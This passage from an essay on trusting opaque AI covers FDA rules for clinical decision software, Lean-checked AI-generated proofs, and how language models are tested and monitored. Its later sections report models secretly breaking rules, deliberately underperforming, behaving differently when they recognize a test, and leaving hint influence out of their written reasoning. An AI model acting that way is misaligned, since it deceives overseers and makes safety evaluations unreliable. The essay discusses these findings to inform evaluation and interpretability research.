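1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from other sensors.
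2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes most of the programs in the medical cases above, because software that reads retinas, mammograms or CT scans counts as a device no matter how well it explains its results. The exemption better suits software like Swartout's digitalis program, which worked from facts about the patient and could show a doctor the reasons for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, and it doesn't give patients a right to see the explanation the doctor sees.

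In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA describes what a doctor needs to review software's advice independently. It recommends that makers state the software's purpose and intended patients, describe its logic or methods in plain language, and say what data they used to develop it. They should also report how well it performed in validation studies and point out when a patient's information is missing or unusual. The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because a doctor may not have time to review its advice. This limit is sensible, given how little time the Copenhagen dispatchers had.

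This guidance doesn't require an interpretable model. A company could describe its neural network, the training data and the validation results in plain language, and a doctor would still not know why the network had recommended a drug for this patient. It is doubtful that she could then "independently review the basis" of the recommendation. She could do so more easily if the software also cited a treatment guideline and the facts about the patient that made the guideline relevant.

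The law therefore treats explanation and evidence as alternatives to some extent. If a doctor can review the software's reasoning, its maker doesn't have to submit evidence of performance to the FDA. Otherwise the software is a device, and its maker usually has to go through the agency's review, which often involves no clinical trial. The FDA reduces this contrast by recommending in its guidance that doctors also see validation results. But the guidance isn't binding, and the agency doesn't check those results before an exempt product goes on sale. The Act lets the FDA bring a type of software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

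The exemption also depends on how the maker intends doctors to use the software, which may differ from how doctors actually use it. In the experiment with mammograms, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. A doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so, especially if the software has been right every other time that week.

Even a careful review can miss an important error. Swartout's program multiplied the dose of digitalis by 0.75 for a patient with high calcium. A doctor can read that rule and agree that high calcium calls for a lower dose. But if the right figure were 0.6, the program would be giving her patient 25% too much of a drug that is toxic just above its effective dose. She would need results from patients to see the error, because the explanation would look just as reasonable with either number.

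## Language models: proofs that can be checked, behaviour that is hard to test

A doctor can review the logic of a dosing rule and still miss a wrong number in it. A mathematical proof is easier to check, because you can determine whether it follows from its assumptions without a trial on patients. That makes mathematics a good place to use a black box. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, and their makers can't follow the models' weights any better than the eye program's makers can follow its weights. But if a language model writes a correct proof, the theorem is true however the model found it.

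The same models also write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on people's computers. Nobody can check in advance everything a model will do in those roles, so people have to predict its behaviour from tests. This is harder if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Hard to find, easy to check

In one mathematical puzzle, each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The aim is to choose as many points as possible without including three different points whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Researchers had a language model write programs that build such sets, kept the better programs and fed them back to the model. Eventually one program built a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

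Nobody knows how the model came up with that program, but anyone with a laptop can check the set. For any two points, exactly one third point makes the three add up to zero. The 512 points form 130,816 pairs, so the laptop only has to work out the third point for each pair and confirm that it isn't in the set.

Most proofs can't be checked by counting, so mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of an argument. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone would write roughly this:

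1. *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, for some whole numbers *m* and *n*.
2. So *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*).
3. *m* + *n* is a whole number, so *a* + *b* is even.

The proof checker Lean accepts a step only if it follows by a permitted rule from an axiom, a definition or something already proved. A person who trusts Lean doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) defend this arrangement on philosophical grounds. They start with the four colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental, because belief in the theorem now depended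 on evidence that carefully written programs usually give true results.

Duede and Davey side with another philosopher, Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a result this morning relies on that proof without first testing her memory. Appel and Haken likewise relied on reasoning that their program carried out for them, in steps they understood. A neural network trained to recognize four-colourable maps would give only the kind of support that a track record gives, even if it had never made a mistake. But if an opaque model writes out a full proof, and a program whose steps people understand checks it, Duede and Davey argue that we can know the theorem in the same way as Appel and Haken did. That holds even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

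### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

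If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, OpenAI published results on fewer than one in ten. A success rate that low would count heavily against a diagnostic program, but it doesn't weaken a proof that has passed a proper check. The evidence of reliability that computational reliabilism requires is unnecessary when people can verify the result itself.

It is still needed for the manuscripts that nobody has verified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), by the mathematician Melissa Lee, reports OpenAI's claim to have formalized 300 of the main results in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42%. The figures agree if each manuscript has one main result, which would leave around 420 without a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute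 of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the unformalized proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean catches this kind of error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct faults in proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

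Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Mathematicians also can't safely assume that the unformalized proofs are as good as the formalized ones. A proof with a hidden gap is harder to put into Lean, so the failures may be concentrated among the manuscripts not yet formalized. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve as well, which would help people judge how far to trust a proof they can't yet check.

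Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The article also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one had been formally verified. Experts will have to check the others the old way, by reading them, and Lee notes that this can take years for a long paper.

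OpenAI has also changed what it promises. For the smaller set of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it said it had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. But it describes the 722 manuscripts as raw research data and warns that unformalized results may be faulty.

### What Lean can't check

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may not be the statement the mathematician had in mind. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. If someone writes a company's income and costs as natural numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof that income minus costs is never negative. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the company's income covers its costs.

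The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists questions to ask about a claimed proof, including whether the whole project compiles without errors, whether Lean checks the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A computer can answer these. Another question is whether the work proves what its author says it proves. To answer that, a person has to read the formal statement and know what it should say. Lean's manual makes the same point about one of its strictest checks, and adds that the user must also trust the people who wrote any imported libraries not to have tampered with what the statement means.

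Reading a statement is much less work than reading its proof. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Kim Morrison suggests that anyone publishing an AI-generated proof should put the claim in a separate file, with no special notation and as few new definitions as possible. Mathematicians could then check one short file and let the computer check the rest. This works less well when the claim depends on long definitions, because each definition can go wrong in the same way as the company's profits.

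The best-known test of these limits is a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions can break down. OpenAI's model produced a 166-page argument that they can, along with a version in Lean. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, reports that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* says that it took two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, and that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch.

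This doesn't show that the result is false. If the final Lean statement means what it should and its proof passes the check, the theorem is true even if the 166 pages argue for it differently. But in that case the Lean proof doesn't verify the argument in those pages, so a mathematician who finds a useful technique on page 90 can't rely on the Lean check to know that it works.

Hansen also argues that ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing makes the translation problem even harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve. The halting problem is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. But such results concern methods that must work for every text. They don't prevent a specialist from settling what one particular theorem means, just as the halting problem doesn't prevent a programmer from seeing that a ten-line program will stop. They also don't undermine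 Duede and Davey's argument, though that argument covers only knowledge of the formal statement.

The written theorem may not be the one mathematicians wanted. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. No program can check whether the theorem is the intended one, because that depends on what the people who set the problem were trying to find out.

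Even a correct proof of the right theorem may leave mathematicians dissatisfied. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), which came out before Hansen's findings, reports that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans". They had hoped that a solution would give them new tools for studying turbulence. An engineer who needs only the answer loses nothing, but mathematicians often value the reasons more than the answer. A rewritten proof might still supply those reasons.

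### A suggestion or the evidence for it

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Eamon Duede explains why opacity causes so little trouble in some scientific work. He uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. A chemist's idea may come from a dream, but that doesn't count against it if the experiment works. Duede argues that a network's opacity matters when its output is itself the claim that needs support, and matters far less when the output only suggests what to investigate.

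In his first example, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic descriptions of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from a knot's geometric measurements. Its accuracy was about 78%, compared with 25% by chance, which gave them good reason to think a link existed. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input and narrowed the search to three quantities. From these they guessed a formula, looked for counterexamples, corrected the formula and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't mention the network, so its validity doesn't depend on how the network made its predictions.

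The second example is about forecasting where aftershocks will occur. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of them, which seismologists hadn't previously considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede says that a theory using those quantities has to meet the usual standards of geophysics to be accepted, so it doesn't matter whether the network represents them internally.

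A 2019 reply supports his point. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers forecast the aftershocks as accurately as the network, which had more than 13,000. The network was more complicated than it needed to be, but that did not make the idea it produced any worse. The complexity would have mattered more if a city had been using the network to decide which districts to evacuate, because the city would have been relying on the forecast itself as evidence.

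The distinction between suggestions and evidence also applies to some of the medical cases. A circle on a lung scan at Urbanside was a suggestion, because the radiologist could look at the spot and decide for herself. A forecast that a patient's cancer has a 12% chance of returning is evidence, because the doctor has nothing else to look at. But an output can change from one to the other without anyone deciding that it should. A radiologist who stops examining the circled spots is treating the circles as evidence, even if the hospital still officially classifies them as suggestions.

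Duede thinks a model's accuracy on test cases is usually not enough to meet scientific disciplines' standards of justification, but Durán disagrees. Neither view helps much when nobody can check the model's output and the record of its past outputs may be misleading.

### When a model can recognize a test

Nobody can currently write "this model will never mislead its users" as a formal statement and have Lean prove it from the model's weights. Duede and Davey leave open whether similar checkers could work outside mathematics. Until checkers can do this, people have to judge how a language model will behave largely by observing how it has behaved, as Hinton recommends.

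Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model fails with probability *p* on each task, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model handling ten million requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

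That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because its training data include a lot of writing about AI tests and its training rewards behaviour that scores well.

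In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI called *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The 26 evaluations contained more than 180 artificial situations, many of them built to tempt a model into hiding something. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases. The researchers then trained it to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting, and the rate fell to 0.4%. For a smaller model, o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

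Those figures are less encouraging because the models often wrote, while working through a task, that they were probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this affected the models' behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that the improvement was partly due to the models' awareness of being tested.

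The possible size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a model recognizes a share *a* of the tests. It takes covert actions at rate *r*₁ in the tests it recognizes and *r*₂ in those it doesn't. The rate the researchers measure is

*a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₂

If the model recognized 90% of the tests and behaved perfectly in all of those, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 4% in situations it took to be real. If it recognized 97%, the measured rate could fall from 13% to 0.4% without any change in how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. o3 seems unlikely to have recognized that many, but the measured rate alone can't rule that out, and models have been getting better at telling tests from real situations.

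Anthropic, a rival company, found the same problem in its own model Claude. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model later that September, says that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests. By February 2026 the problem had led an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, to decline to make a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 without substantial further experiments. According to that model's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests but found that the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would reveal little about its real tendencies.

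None of this shows that these models behave badly when they take a situation to be real. Most people who drive more carefully when they see a police car still drive acceptably without one. Some of the tests are easy to recognize because they are far-fetched, and developers can make them more realistic or rerun conversations from actual use. Real conversations are good evidence of how a model handles ordinary requests, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle situations that haven't come up yet, such as having control over a company's computers for the first time.

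### Whether anyone should try to read the network

If a model can behave differently when it is tested, one alternative is to look at what happens inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network calculates. They look for patterns in its internal numbers that correspond to recognizable ideas, and trace how one pattern leads to another.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He calls it unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He wants something like a brain scan for models, which could reveal a tendency to deceive even if the model never showed it in a test, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems this way by 2027. As grounds for hope, he reports that researchers found more than 30 million patterns, or "features",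 in one of its models, though he thinks even a small model may contain a billion. He also describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools.

The exercise is good evidence that the tools can help. But the teams knew there was a fault to find, and a team that finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is sound or its tools are too weak.

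In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott answer that the whole approach is a mistake. They argue that a network's behaviour emerges from so many small interactions that no explanation short enough for a person to understand could be faithful to it, just as meteorologists don't predict storms by following molecules. They also point to a decade of disappointing results. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how one large model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and their explanation held only partly when they changed the question's format.

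Hendrycks and Hiscott don't want people to stop looking inside. They prefer to start from the behaviour and look for large-scale patterns that go with it. A simple version takes three steps:

1. Run the model on many honest statements and many dishonest ones, and record its internal numbers each time as a list *h*.
2. Subtract the average list for the dishonest statements from the average for the honest ones, which gives a list *v*.
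3. For a new statement, multiply each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and add up the results. A high total suggests honesty.

This method doesn't explain how the model produces a lie, and it doesn't need to. Its weakness is that the dishonest examples are usually lies that researchers told the model to write. A lie that a model came up with for its own purposes might look different inside the model. A pathologist can tell the makers of a skin classifier which lesions were cancers, but nobody has a collection of confirmed lies of this kind to test the method on.

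Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he doubts that interpretability tools will ever justify great confidence that a model is safe, because they miss too much and can't show that something is absent. He thinks ordinary tests can't justify such confidence either, so developers should combine several imperfect methods. Later that year his team set out a more practical programme, in which researchers no longer aim to explain a network fully and judge their tools by whether they help with specific tasks.

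The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that this middle position is the most useful for now. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns associated with the thought of being tested. When they suppressed these patterns and reran some of the tests, misbehaviour became more common in some of the runs. They didn't need a complete account of the network, which fits what Hendrycks and Hiscott say, but no test from outside could have given them the same information. The result depends on whether they identified the patterns correctly. If suppressing them also damaged the model otherwise, the extra misbehaviour might be a side effect.

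### Reasons in the model's own words

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer the explanation that other black boxes lack. Unlike a heat map, this text can affect the answer, because the model uses what it has already written as input for what it writes next. But the text may not show everything that led to the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how much the text leaves out. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The rest of the time they gave other reasons,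 much like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. Both models are now old, and the figures for newer ones may differ.

A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so hints are a hard case for monitoring written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues (2025), argues that the text should reveal more on difficult tasks, because the model has to use it as working memory. A model that needs 40 steps to plan a deception may have to write some of them down. The paper calls this opportunity for monitoring fragile, because further training could make the text less informative or replace it with internal calculations that nobody can read.

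A misleading account of the reasoning behind a mathematical proof does limited damage. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of its families of results, and an error in one of them would not affect the Lean proof. Apollo and OpenAI had no such check when they studied covert actions. They learned that the models were treating some situations as tests mainly from what the models wrote. A developer who trained a model never to mention being tested might still measure the same 0.4% rate of covert actions, but would lose the best available reason to doubt that figure.
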